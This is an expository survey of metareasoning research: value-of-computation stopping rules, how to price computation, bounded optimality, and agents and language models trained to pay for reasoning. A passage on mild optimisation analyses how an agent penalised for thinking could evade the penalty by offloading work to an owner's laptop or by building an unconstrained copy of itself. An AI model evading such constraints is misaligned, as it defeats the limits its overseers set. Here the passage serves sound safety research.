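In a comparison of policies on problems with 25 options, each with an unknown success rate, and over a wide range of simulation costs, the blinkered policy had the smallest total loss, counting both poor choices and the cost of simulating. The one-step rule stopped improving as the cost of each simulation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice. The bandit algorithm UCB1 also did worse than the blinkered policy, even with a good stopping rule added.

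The blinkered policy requires each computation to give information about only one option. If two of the robot's routes share a corridor, simulating the corridor gives information about both, so the policy doesn't apply directly.

### Learning how far ahead to look

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, propose a method that works for such problems too. The improvement from the best sequence of computations should lie between two quantities that are easier to calculate, the one-step gain and the value of perfect information. Their method estimates the value of a computation as

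w₁ × (one-step gain) + w₂ × (value of perfect information) + w₃ × (value of perfect information about whatever this computation bears on) − w₄ × (cost).

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, to allow for the cost of later computations. A program finds the weights by trying different settings on simulated problems.

In the charger example, the one-step gain after one success is zero, but perfect information would still be worth 1/24, or about 0.042. With w₄ set to 1, the method runs another simulation if the weight on perfect information exceeds 0.24. After two successes, perfect information is worth only 0.016, so the weight would have to exceed 0.64 for the method to continue. Any weight between 0.24 and 0.64 gives the right decision in both cases.

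Callaway and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of problem that required choosing between computations. In one, the agent had two to five options with unknown success rates. In the other, it planned a path through a branching tree with a hidden reward of 1 or −1 at each point, and could pay to reveal rewards before setting off. The scores are averages after subtracting the cost of computing:

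| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a path (per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | Not calculated for larger trees |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 (adapted version) |
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The blinkered policy did slightly better than the learned method in the first problem, where its assumption holds, and worse in the second, where one reward can affect many paths. For the two smallest tree sizes, the learned method reached 98.4% of the best possible score. The deep Q-network, a general-purpose reinforcement-learning system, did worse than the one-step rule even though it trained on more than 200,000 simulated problems. The learned method trained on fewer than a fifth as many, probably because it had only a few weights to find.

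When the agent had to choose an option, the learned method beat the one-step rule only for costs below 0.03. A third test, in which the agent decided only when to stop gathering evidence and make a prediction, shows why. At a cost of 0.1, the one-step gain minus the cost fully predicted the true value of a computation. At 0.001, the best predictor of that value gave more weight to the value of perfect information than to the one-step gain, and multiplied the cost by 4.5.

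### When choosing computations takes time too

None of these scores includes the time an agent spends choosing what to compute. Callaway and colleagues included that time in a simulated emergency, in which a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Each simulation on the manager's one supercomputer predicts whether the tornado would damage a particular city badly enough to justify evacuation.

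Evacuating a city carries a loss of 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits badly carries a loss of 20, so the manager should evacuate if the chance of serious damage is above 5%. The initial estimate is 10%. One reassuring simulation lowers it to exactly 5%, where evacuating and staying are equally good, so the one-step gain is zero. A second reassuring simulation lowers it to 3.3%, and staying then has an expected loss of 0.67, compared with 1 for evacuating. Under the one-step rule, the manager has no reason to run even the first simulation, although two could prevent an unnecessary evacuation.

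The learned method took about 1 millisecond to choose which simulation to run when there were 10 cities, and 3 milliseconds when there were 30. Each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The researchers allowed 3.6 seconds for each choice, which meant giving up at most one simulation, and the method still led to better evacuations than dividing simulations evenly among the cities. In further tests with unrealistically fast simulations, it often did better than even division when it had time for only half as many simulations. It was no longer worthwhile when choosing a simulation took much longer than running one.

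These times exclude training, which happens beforehand and is more worthwhile if the manager will face many similar emergencies. Calculating the value of perfect information exactly can also take too long, because the time required grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities.

The amount of information a computation provides is a poor basis for ranking it, but can help to rule it out. Suppose the robot has no idea which of two routes is faster, but the wrong choice would mean a loss of only 0.01. It is also 90% sure that a stair gate is shut, and being wrong about that would mean a loss of 1. Checking the routes provides 1 bit of information and reduces the expected loss by 0.005. Checking the gate provides only 0.47 bits but reduces the expected loss by 0.1. Tuisov proves that the mismatch between information and gain can be arbitrarily large. He also proves that if the possible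 losses are bounded, a computation that provides very little information about what matters must have a small one-step gain.

### Stopping a search in Go

In games, a program may run thousands of simulations before each move, so a single extra result hardly changes an average. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *VOI-aware MCTS*, point out that the one-step gain is then often zero. They instead ask what the program could gain by spending all its remaining simulations on one move, and derive an upper limit on that gain. Divided by the number of remaining simulations, the limit for a move that is currently behind is

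2 × (1 − a)/n × e^(−1.37 × g² × n),

where a is the leading move's average score, n is the number of simulations so far of the move that is behind, and g is the gap between their averages. For the leading move, the second-best average replaces 1 − a, and n counts the leader's own simulations.

Suppose the leader averages 0.6 over 100 simulations and its rival averages 0.5 over 20. The limit is about 0.030 for the rival and 0.0025 for the leader, so the program should simulate the rival next. It can stop when the limits for all moves are below the cost of a simulation. Calculating each limit takes only a few arithmetic operations and doesn't require initial probabilities for how good each move is.

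Hay and colleagues used this approach in the Go program that won up to 64% of its games against standard UCT. The 64% came from 1,000 games with a budget of 10,000 simulations per move. The researchers tried several values for the cost of a simulation and settled on one millionth of a win. Stopping early and saving simulations for later moves helped most at intermediate budgets. With a small budget, stopping early led to poor moves, and with a large one, later moves gained little from the extra simulations. In Tolpin and Shimony's test, both programs used the same average number of simulations per position, and the new method still won more often at most budgets.

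These programs estimated the value of simulations only for the move they were about to make. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) shows that this ignores the computation an agent can do after that move. In its example, one room has two boxes of money and another has five, and you may open one box in the room you choose. If the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a blind pick is worth 0.5 on average in either room. If you can look inside the boxes after entering, the room with five is better, because the best of five boxes is worth 0.83 on average and the better of two is worth 0.67.

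A game program is in a similar position, because it can simulate again after its first move. Sezener and Dayan calculate each move's value twice, once as if the program will learn nothing more and once as if it will resolve all its uncertainty. The value with a limited number of further simulations lies between the two. Choosing simulations by either measure gave results competitive with the best existing methods. The researchers did not search through whole sequences of future simulations, because this would add to the computing they were trying to save.

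A program can also learn when to stop searching without estimating how much another simulation would gain. In *Learning to Stop*, Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) found that in 62% of positions in full-size Go, a strong program favored the same move after one simulation as after 6,400. They trained neural networks to predict whether stopping now could lead to a worse move than finishing the search. In NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal, the resulting program used an average of 2,453 simulations per move and won 46.5% of its games against ordinary search with 6,400. Ordinary search with 2,400 simulations won 34% against the same opponent.

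Each check required running an extra neural network, so the program checked only a few times per move, for example after 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Training the networks took 20,000 games of self-play. The method has no explicit penalty for computation. Instead, the designers adjusted how certain the program had to be before it stopped searching and measured the effect on its win rate.

### Planning while the world moves

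So far we have assumed that the situation stays the same while the agent computes. But a drone in a strong wind must either use power to hold its position while it plans or let the wind carry it. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues study agents that must decide at each step whether to follow their current plan or use the step to improve it. The right choice depends on both the state of the world and how far the planning has progressed.

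They prove that making this choice optimally is at most polynomially harder than running the planner, but their formulation involves running the planner to completion first, which limits the result's practical value. In practice they use a one-step rule, which assumes the agent will never plan again after the current step. The agent repeats the calculation at every step, so it can still plan for longer.

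The planner keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action and lowers these limits as it works. The rule predicts the next reduction from the last one. In the better of the two versions, the next reduction is the last one multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, and that number is the same for every action.

For example, suppose the limits for actions A and B are now 20 and 22, and the last planning step lowered them by 2 and 8. If the random fraction is ρ, the next limits will be 20 − 2ρ and 22 − 8ρ, so B becomes the better choice if ρ is above 1/3. The lower of the two new limits averages 17.67, while A's new limit averages 19. Another planning step is therefore worth taking if it costs less than 1.33 and the world doesn't change during planning. The time needed for this estimate is proportional to the number of actions times the number of places the agent might drift to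 while planning.

The researchers tested the rule on a grid of 100 by 100 squares with strong winds, averaging across 1,000 runs for each condition. In the simplest world, the agent stayed still while it planned. Its starting policy had an expected cost of 1,089 in one set of conditions, compared with 104 for the best policy, so planning could help a lot. The rule did better than every alternative, including planning for a fixed number of steps at the start, even when the researchers chose the best number for each condition. In a second world, planning and moving both cost 100 at the starting square and about 10 elsewhere. The agent soon moved away and planned where the cost was lower.

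The rule did badly in a third world, where the wind moved the agent while it planned, usually away from the goal. The best approach was to plan for one to three steps and then move. The agent often did well, but sometimes the wind carried it to a square it had not seen before. It had no record of earlier reductions there, so it had to plan again while the wind pushed it further away. The agent did much better in a fourth world, where extra winds could carry it back towards the goal.

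Looking several planning steps ahead made Lin and colleagues' results worse, because each prediction was based on the previous one and the errors accumulated. In the charger example, looking further ahead helped because the robot had the exact probability of every simulated result. A designer who has only rough predictions of what computing will achieve may do better with the one-step rule, even though it tends to stop too early.

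These agents also have to stop acting while they plan, but many robots don't. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that begin carrying out a plan before they have finished making it. This gives them more time to search, but they may start with the wrong action, which is especially risky if they can't undo it. Finding the best compromise is intractable in general, but the researchers solve some special cases in polynomial time and find several simpler methods that work well on test problems. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) presents a planner that can start an action in the middle of its search. A cleaning robot with this planner could start down the corridor both routes share while it simulates the rest of the journey, but it would have more reason to wait before going through a door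 that locks behind it.

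## Setting the price of computation and ending the regress

All the stopping rules above need a cost, c, for each computation. In the charger example c was 0.01, on a scale where reaching the charger is worth 1, so a simulation had to raise the robot's chance of arriving by more than one percentage point to be worth running. But a computer's work is measured in seconds, joules and dollars, and somebody has to convert these into the units of the agent's objective.

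### Where the price comes from

Energy and money are the easiest to convert, because the agent could have spent them on something else. Suppose a full battery lets the cleaning robot remove 200 pieces of dirt, each worth 1, and a simulation uses a thousandth of the charge. If the robot normally runs its battery down, the simulation costs 0.2. If it always returns to the charger with half its charge left, the simulation costs only the electricity. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also counts risk and human attention among the things an agent spends on deciding what to do. A robot that keeps asking its owner for advice may use very little power but still have a high cost in the owner's attention.

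Sometimes the designer has a budget for computation instead of a price. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) studies agents that incur a cost each time they switch from one learned routine to another. To earn a high return while keeping this cost low, it subtracts the cost from the reward, which leaves an ordinary decision problem with one number to maximise. The designer can then raise the price until the agent's average use of computation is within the budget.

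If a deadline is known, an agent can think until it arrives without losing anything, but thinking past it can lose everything. If the deadline is unknown, every second of thinking puts the agent's current plan at risk. Suppose a lift door will close without warning within the next 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely, and a robot has a plan worth 0.5 that requires the lift. Waiting one second at the start has a 10% chance of losing the plan, which is an expected loss of 0.05. If the door is still open after 8 seconds, waiting another second has a 50% chance of losing the plan, and the expected loss rises to 0.25.

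Discounting also penalizes delay. With γ = 0.9, taking one step of thought before acting reduces the value of a plan worth 10 by 1, and of a plan worth 100 by 10. Hanna and Corrado point out that if a thought takes 1/k as long as an action, its discount factor could be γ^(1/k). If a robot can have ten thoughts in the time it takes to move once, each thought would then reduce the value of the plan worth 10 by about 0.1.

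The remaining source is *opportunity cost*, the reward that the agent could have earned while it was thinking. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, use it to model when animals deliberate and when they act from habit. The cost is the average reward rate multiplied by the thinking time. An agent that earns 2 units a minute and thinks for 30 seconds therefore pays

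2 units per minute × 0.5 minutes = 1 unit.

An agent that earns 2 units of reward a minute gives up 1 unit when it thinks for 30 seconds, so it should think only if it expects the thought to improve its decision by more than 1 unit. An agent that earns 0.2 units a minute gives up only 0.1 for the same thought, so it should think more often.

This assumes the agent could have used the time for something else. *Performance-gated deliberation* considers long series of trials in which deciding early usually shortens the trial and leaves time for more. If every trial lasts a minute however soon the agent decides, the agent gives up nothing by thinking during that minute.

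The reward rate also depends on how much the agent thinks. Suppose it makes one decision a minute without thinking, and each decision earns 2 units. Thinking for 30 seconds adds 1.5 units per decision, so the agent earns 3.5 units every 1.5 minutes, or 2.33 a minute. Another 30 seconds would add 1.1 units but lower the rate to 2.30 a minute, because the agent would earn 4.6 units every 2 minutes. At the new rate of 2.33, 30 seconds is worth 1.17 units, more than the 1.1 gained, so the agent correctly stops. At the old rate of 2, 30 seconds is worth only 1 unit, so the agent would wrongly keep thinking.

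*The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of time into two parts that explain the difference. The first 30 seconds of thought has an opportunity cost of 1, based on what the agent earns when it isn't thinking, and an *apportionment cost* of 0.17, because thinking takes up a share of the agent's total time.

Adding up prices for computation from several sources can count the same delay twice. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 10. Delaying all of it by one step lowers its value to 9, a loss equal to one step's reward. Discounting already includes the opportunity cost in this example, so an agent that also subtracted it from its reward would think too little.

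### When a constant price is good enough

A constant price suits an agent that runs many similar computations, as long as their total cost is small and the situation hardly changes while it computes. Russell and Subramanian give the example of keeping a taxi waiting. They add that no environment strictly has a fixed time cost, because utilities have a finite range, so the agent can't keep losing the same amount forever. A linear penalty is still a useful approximation for short times and small costs. But at 0.01 per simulation, the charging robot would lose 10 by running 1,000 simulations, when it can lose at most 1 by missing the charger.

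*Computational Limits*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates a straight-line time penalty with an *anytime algorithm*, which always has an answer ready and improves it as time passes. The agent does best to stop after about 2.5 units of time. If it waits longer than 4.3 units, it would have done better to act on its first guess. According to the textbook, the real penalty is rarely a straight line, because it usually depends on deadlines that the agent may not know.

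For agents that use outside tools, such as search services, *Cognitive Friction* (2026) replaces the constant price with one that rises with network congestion and accumulated delay. Suppose a query takes 1 second on a quiet network and 20 seconds on a busy one. An agent that earns 2 units a minute would give up 0.03 units in the first case and 0.67 in the second. An agent that used the average price would query too often when the network was busy and too rarely when it was quiet.

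### What goes wrong when the price is wrong

An agent may never stop thinking if thinking is free. The post *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes a machine that sells tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1. The player may buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the highest. As in the earlier satisficing example, the player should stop buying once a ticket reaches a threshold, which is 1 − √(2c) if each ticket costs c. At c = 0.02 the threshold is 0.8, and the player buys five tickets on average. At c = 0.0002 it is 0.98, and the average is fifty. At c = 0 the threshold is 1, so the player keeps buying indefinitely.

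Discounting alone doesn't solve the problem if the agent faces only losses, a case that Hanna and Corrado's model excludes. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 counts as only 3.5 if the agent thinks for ten steps first, and thinking forever avoids it. If each thought also costs c, thinking forever costs c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c, which is still better than losing 10 whenever c is below 1. Opportunity cost can fail in the same way. An agent that loses 2 units a minute appears to gain 1 unit by thinking for 30 seconds, but the gain is real only if the losses stop while it thinks. If a leaking pipe were causing them, they would continue.

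A price can also cover too little computation. If the robot pays 0.01 for each simulation on its own processor but nothing for simulations on its owner's laptop, it will send the work to the laptop, and its price for thinking will be zero.

### Using the price to make agents milder

The ticket example comes from a proposal to make agents safer by penalising them for thinking. A small mistake in an objective can do great damage if a powerful agent searches for whatever scores highest. *Mild optimisation* means searching less hard and accepting a plan that is good enough. The agents in the proposal are *embedded*, meaning that their thinking is a physical process in the world they act on, so a utility function can refer to that thinking. An agent penalised for thinking still maximises expected utility, but its best choice may be to accept the first good plan, as the ticket buyer does.

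A commenter objected that such an agent could build a copy of itself without the constraint, because it cares about its own efficiency but not its successors'. The author agreed that a good measure of thinking would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to specify. But even a poor measure might make the agent mild at first, and a mild agent is less likely to find a plan that defeats the measure.

Suppose the robot has 1,000 possible plans, of which 200 are good enough, and one of those 200 is to have the laptop do its thinking. A robot that compares every plan will choose that one, because it avoids the price of computation and so scores highest. A robot that examines plans in random order and takes the first acceptable one has a 1 in 200 chance of choosing it.

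The author recognised that the protection weakens as decisions accumulate. If the chance is the same at every decision, the robot has a 39% chance of choosing the laptop at least once within 100 decisions and a 99% chance within 1,000. Partial escapes also lower the cost of computation, so the agent searches harder and becomes more likely to escape completely. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly from mild to extreme.

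The assumption of random order is another weakness. An agent that has learned to propose promising plans first, like those Van de Wiele and colleagues trained, might consider the laptop plan early because it is so good. The author does not expect a straightforward version of the proposal to work, and presents it as a direction for research.

### Deciding how to decide

Even when the price of computation is correct, the agent must still decide how much to think, which itself takes thought. Economists who model limited reasoners often assume that this decision requires no computation. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) describes work by Halpern and Pass, and separately by Alaoui and Penta, in which an agent chooses an algorithm, or decides whether to go on reasoning, by comparing the expected improvement with the cost of the computation. But there is little reason to expect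 an agent that can't work out the best action to be able to work out the best way of choosing one. Adding a further decision about how to choose the method leads to the endless regress that Savage expected.

In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) uses a small model adapted from his work with Bernard Walliser to show that the answers at successive levels may never settle. A firm observes the wage and decides how much to produce. At the first level, it finds the most profitable output for each wage, say 50 units when wages are high and 100 when they are low. The firm has to pay programmers for this calculation, which leaves out their pay. The second level includes that pay but leaves out the cost of its own calculation, and every later level also leaves out its own cost.

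Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to implement if it contains more distinct decisions. When wages are high, the constant rule "produce 50" gives the same output as the full rule and costs less, so the firm chooses it at the second level. When wages are low, the firm chooses "produce 100" at that level. But choosing between these two constant rules according to the wage is itself a rule with two distinct decisions, so the firm replaces it at the third level for the same reason. The regress ends only if the firm's best output is the same at every wage.

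Mongin considers an infinite regress harmless if it reaches a stable answer at some level, and a firm can guarantee stability with a routine such as "optimise twice, then keep the result". He concludes that optimising, which means recalculating at every level, can be irrational. He calls this an argument, not an impossibility theorem. The argument depends on the wage affecting the costs at every level, and the outcome could be quite different if it didn't.

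Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, reaches a more favourable conclusion. In his example, a person can take $100 or an amount f(1), which is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The definition settles the answer, but the person doesn't know it. If both answers seem equally likely, each option is worth $100. Knowing the answer would raise the average to $150, so testing the number is worth up to $50. (Somebody who knew that only about one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime would take f(1) without testing.)

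The person may also be unsure which test to use, how long it will take, or whether to buy a book of algorithms first. Lipman builds a sequence of ever larger sets of options:

- D₀ contains the actions, which here are the two payments.
- D₁ adds every procedure for reducing uncertainty about the actions.
- D₂ adds every procedure for reducing uncertainty about the procedures in D₁, and so on.

The aim is to reach a complete set, one that already contains every way of reducing the uncertainty about its own members. Going through all the finite levels is generally not enough, because a procedure that uses one computation from D₁, then one from D₂, then one from D₃ and so on belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence beyond the finite levels, using the infinite numbers of set theory. He proves that the sets eventually stop growing as long as there is some limit, possibly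 infinite, on how many aspects of the uncertainty one computation can draw on.

In the complete set, no higher-level decision remains, and Lipman argues that the person must choose whatever seems best. The economist, not the person, goes through the infinite sequence. The proof doesn't show how to construct the set, and it takes the person's beliefs as given, however wrong they are. It therefore justifies a modelling assumption but gives a designer no procedure to run.

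The two results are compatible. Lipman proves that a complete list of options exists, while Mongin shows that the recommended rule can keep changing when every calculation leaves out its own cost.

### Judging the program instead of the decision

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes two common replies to the regress in philosophy. One weakens the standards of rationality. The other judges behaviour by the process that produced it. Russell and Subramanian's solution for machines resembles the second. They compare four standards by asking what has to be optimal:

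| Standard | What has to be optimal | Why it is hard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Each action, at the moment the agent must act | Choosing takes time |
| Calculative rationality | The action the agent eventually chooses, judged by the situation when it began thinking | The action may come far too late |
| Metalevel rationality | The computations and the action, for each decision | Choosing the computations also takes time |
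| Bounded optimality | The program, for a given machine and set of environments | Somebody has to find the program |

A chess program that eventually chooses the right move is calculatively rational, even if it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality accounts for the time computation takes, but choosing which computations to run is also a hard problem. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves hardness results for three basic cases: dividing time among several problems, choosing which possible actions to investigate, and choosing which tests to run to identify the state of the world.

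Bounded optimality avoids this by comparing complete programs. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility that program l achieves on machine M in the set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E),

where the maximum is over all programs that M can run. V covers everything that happens while the program runs. If the program wastes time deciding how to think, its score falls, so no higher level is needed to account for that time. A program that reacts without any deliberation may win. The designer doesn't need a separate c either, provided that the utility function includes the battery, the delay and anything else the computation uses up.

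Russell and Subramanian find such programs for a simple class of machines, with a mail sorter as their example. The sorter must send each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. It can run several procedures in sequence and act on the best answer it has when time runs out. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline of 10 seconds, the sorter should run the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds, and a signal marks its arrival, that procedure finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes half the time and has an expected value of 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better.

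Changing the processor can reverse the choice. On one twice as fast, the 7-second procedure takes 3.5 seconds and is worth 0.65 × 0.7 ≈ 0.46, while the 5-second one takes 2.5 seconds and is worth 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.38. The best program for one processor and one pattern of deliveries may therefore be a poor choice after an upgrade or in a busier post office.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard that depends less on the machine. A program has *asymptotic bounded optimality* if there is some number k such that, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. In the worst-case version, this has to hold only for environments above some level of complexity. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare how algorithms' running times grow.

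This makes it possible to build one program for many kinds of time pressure. The *universal program* runs a program suited to a 1-second deadline, then programs for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. If the real deadline is t seconds, running every program up to and including the first one suited to a deadline of at least t takes less than 4t seconds in total. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them all by the deadline. If the environment has a time cost instead of a deadline, somebody must also tell the program how good an answer must be before it stops, because that depends on c.

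The weaker standard guarantees nothing about performance on the designer's actual machine. A sorter that needs a processor four times as fast may miss most of its deadlines on the current one, and the definition sets no upper limit on k, so it could be a million.

### Who finds the program

The definition also doesn't provide a way to find the best program. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 10^20,000,000 different programs. Russell and Subramanian admit they can't identify the best one, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to reach outside simple classes of program.

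The designer's own search also takes computation, which V leaves out. Bounded optimality therefore ends the regress for the agent by moving the last unexamined decision to the designer. This is often worthwhile, because the designer searches once and the agent may use the resulting program many times. If the search takes computation equivalent to 1,000 units of reward and the robot goes on to make a million decisions, that comes to 0.001 units per decision. The designer gains nothing by moving the work if the decision will arise only once.

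Learning can do part of the search. Russell and Subramanian prove that if the sorter learns procedures within ε of the best available and estimates their quality to within δ, the program it builds from them will probably be within ε + 2δ of the best. Their analysis assumes that the learning algorithm runs outside the agent. If the agent itself learns as it works and its program is too small, it may never settle on one best program and may have to keep rewriting itself as each version becomes obsolete.

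## Training agents and language models to pay for their own thinking

Under bounded optimality, someone still has to find the best program. Reinforcement learning can do much of that search if the reward includes a penalty for computation. The designer gives the agent actions that control its own computation, subtracts a penalty from the reward each time it computes, and trains it in the usual way. The agent then learns from experience which computations increase its reward enough to outweigh the penalty.

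### Atari agents that pay for each decision

*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solar panel that turns to follow the sun. Its controller runs on electricity the owner could have sold, so the natural reward is the energy gathered minus the energy used for computing.

They tested the idea on Atari video games. The standard agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), looks at the screen and chooses an action 12 times a second. The researchers' version, Compute DQN, also chooses how long to repeat the action, for one, two, four or eight of the usual intervals. It can therefore decide as often as 12 times a second or as rarely as 1.5 times, and it computes almost nothing in between. Each new decision costs c. If the agent repeats an action for τ intervals, training moves its estimate of that choice's value towards

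(R₁ − c) + γR₂ + … + γ^(τ−1)R_τ + γ^τ × (estimated value of the best next choice).

An action that lasts eight intervals carries one charge, whereas eight separate decisions carry eight.

Electricity use has no natural equivalent in game points, so the researchers set c, the penalty for each decision, separately for each game. It equaled the average reward per time step that the standard agent earned. If that agent averaged 0.1 points a step, each decision subtracted 0.1 points. This has the form of an opportunity cost, but a decision takes no game time, so the agent misses no game reward while deciding. In a real application, the researchers would expect the designer to base c on the actual trade-off between the goal and the cost of computing.

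Compute DQN and the standard agent each trained for 40 million decisions, with ten runs for each of 46 games. Compute DQN scored higher in 75% of the games. Its largest gain was 487%, in Amidar, and its largest loss was 30%, in DemonAttack. It averaged 3.6 decisions a second, compared with 12 for the standard agent.

The higher scores don't show that penalizing computation makes an agent play better. Orenstein and colleagues were not trying to raise scores, and they offer several other explanations. Repeating an action can make it easier to learn which action earned a reward, and it can help the agent reach parts of the game it would otherwise rarely reach. Compute DQN also played through more of each game during training. At 12 decisions a second, 40 million decisions cover 200 million frames, while at 3.6 a second they would cover about 670 million. Testing a version that could repeat actions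 but had no penalty for making decisions would help to separate these explanations.

The evidence that the agent responds to the charge is stronger. In three games, the researchers varied c between a tenth and ten times its usual value, and higher charges led to fewer decisions. Scores hardly changed in Pong, but they fell in Breakout and Asterix when the charge was high. The agents also timed their decisions sensibly. In Pong, the agent usually decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle. In Breakout, it decided more often as the ball sped up and the paddle shrank, and less often while the ball bounced around behind the wall of blocks.

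In Breakout, charging the agent from the start of training halved its decision rate within the first million decisions, before it could play well. An agent that can't yet earn points by deciding carefully does best to avoid the charge by deciding less often. The rate rose again as the agent improved, but in a harder game an agent might never discover what more frequent decisions could earn.

### Learning how long to search

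Compute DQN controls when it computes, but each decision involves the same amount of work. *Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) trains an agent that controls how long it plans before each move. The agent builds on Thinker, which treats each step through a tree of imagined moves as an action and learns which branches to explore. Thinker always takes the same number of search steps before a real move. Wang added a "finish search" action and a penalty for every internal step.

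The test was a packing problem with nine items and a bag that holds 20 pounds. The agent adds one item at a time, and the best possible packing earns a total of 1. Two harder versions add a bonus of 1 or 2 for an optimal packing. The table gives some of the results, with charges subtracted from the scores. The fixed search uses whichever length did best at each charge.

| Task | Charge per step | Score: learned length | Score: best fixed length | Steps per move: learned | Steps per move: fixed |
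|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.0005 | 0.960 | 0.948 | 4.5 | 9 |
| No bonus | 0.002 | 0.933 | 0.900 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.002 | 1.899 | 1.839 | 6.9 | 13 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 1.600 | 3.8 | 9 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 2.767 | 19.8 | 19 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0.0015 | 2.768 | 2.669 | 8.7 | 13 |

Dynamic Thinker, which learned how long to search, usually scored higher than the agents with fixed search lengths. It scored lower at the highest charge in both bonus tasks, and at the lowest charges when the bonus was 2. It could have searched for the same number of steps as any of the fixed-length agents, so where it scored lower, training had failed to find a better policy that was available to it.

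The agent also learned to search at different points in different tasks. With no bonus and a charge of 0.0005, it didn't search before choosing the first item and searched more as the bag filled. With a bonus of 2 and a charge of 0.0015, it often searched for the maximum of 20 steps before choosing the first item, because one wrong item can rule out the bonus.

### Reasoning tokens as computational actions

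A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A reasoning model writes some working before its answer, and in training the grader usually scores only the answer. Each token of working is a computational action because it affects the answer only through what the model writes next.

Hanna and Corrado's theory predicts that learning favours thinking only when it leads to a better part of the existing policy. They looked for this condition in 11 language models by asking each to add five four-digit numbers. Half of the 2,000 prompts stopped at the equals sign, and the other half continued with the correct partial sums, leaving one addition to do. Every model was more accurate with the partial sums. Accuracy rose from 5% to 96% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 29% in Tulu-2-7B, which improved least.

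The researchers supplied the partial sums and didn't train any of the models, so the experiment shows that correct working helps these models, but not that they would learn to produce it. The gain remains large even with heavy discounting. If the working takes 60 tokens and γ is 0.99 per token, a 96% chance of a correct answer is worth about 0.53, still ten times as much as the 5% chance without the working.

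Many reasoning models train without any discount or charge, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, changed this with a reward based on the value of computation. For a question x with correct answer y, the reward for a piece of reasoning z is

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − 0.1 × (number of tokens in z).

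The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on the ones with above-average reward for that question. They did this five times, using questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic.

Because the method compares pieces of reasoning for the same question, log P(y | x) cancels. Ten extra tokens are worth writing if they multiply the probability of the correct answer by at least e, or about 2.7. This scale favours small improvements on questions the model will probably get wrong anyway. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 1% justifies 23 tokens, while raising it from 50% to 99% justifies only about 7, although the second improvement produces over 50 times as many extra correct answers.

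De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with STaR, which trains a model on any reasoning that led to a correct answer, whatever its length. With their method, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 171 tokens per answer, compared with 223 under STaR, and an 8-billion-parameter one used 146, compared with 215. Accuracy was slightly higher than with STaR for both the smaller model (50.1 against 47.4) and the larger one (63.5 against 61.9), but the margins of error overlapped. The smaller model learned to halve its reasoning on questions it could already answer without reasoning. In the larger model, the proportional difference in reasoning length between easy and hard questions was the same as with STaR.

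Both models also used fewer tokens on a broad test of knowledge outside their training data. The smaller model scored 29.5, compared with 27.0 with STaR, while the larger one scored 36.4, compared with 40.2. These margins of error overlap too, so it is unclear whether the larger model lost accuracy.

### What a token should cost

The right amount of reasoning depends on the price of a token relative to the value of a correct answer. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly with 500 tokens of reasoning, 85% with 2,000 and 88% with 8,000. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the average values after paying for the tokens are:

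| Price per token | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.600 | 0.450 | −0.720 |
| 0.00005 | 0.675 | 0.750 | 0.480 |
| 0.000002 | 0.699 | 0.846 | 0.864 |

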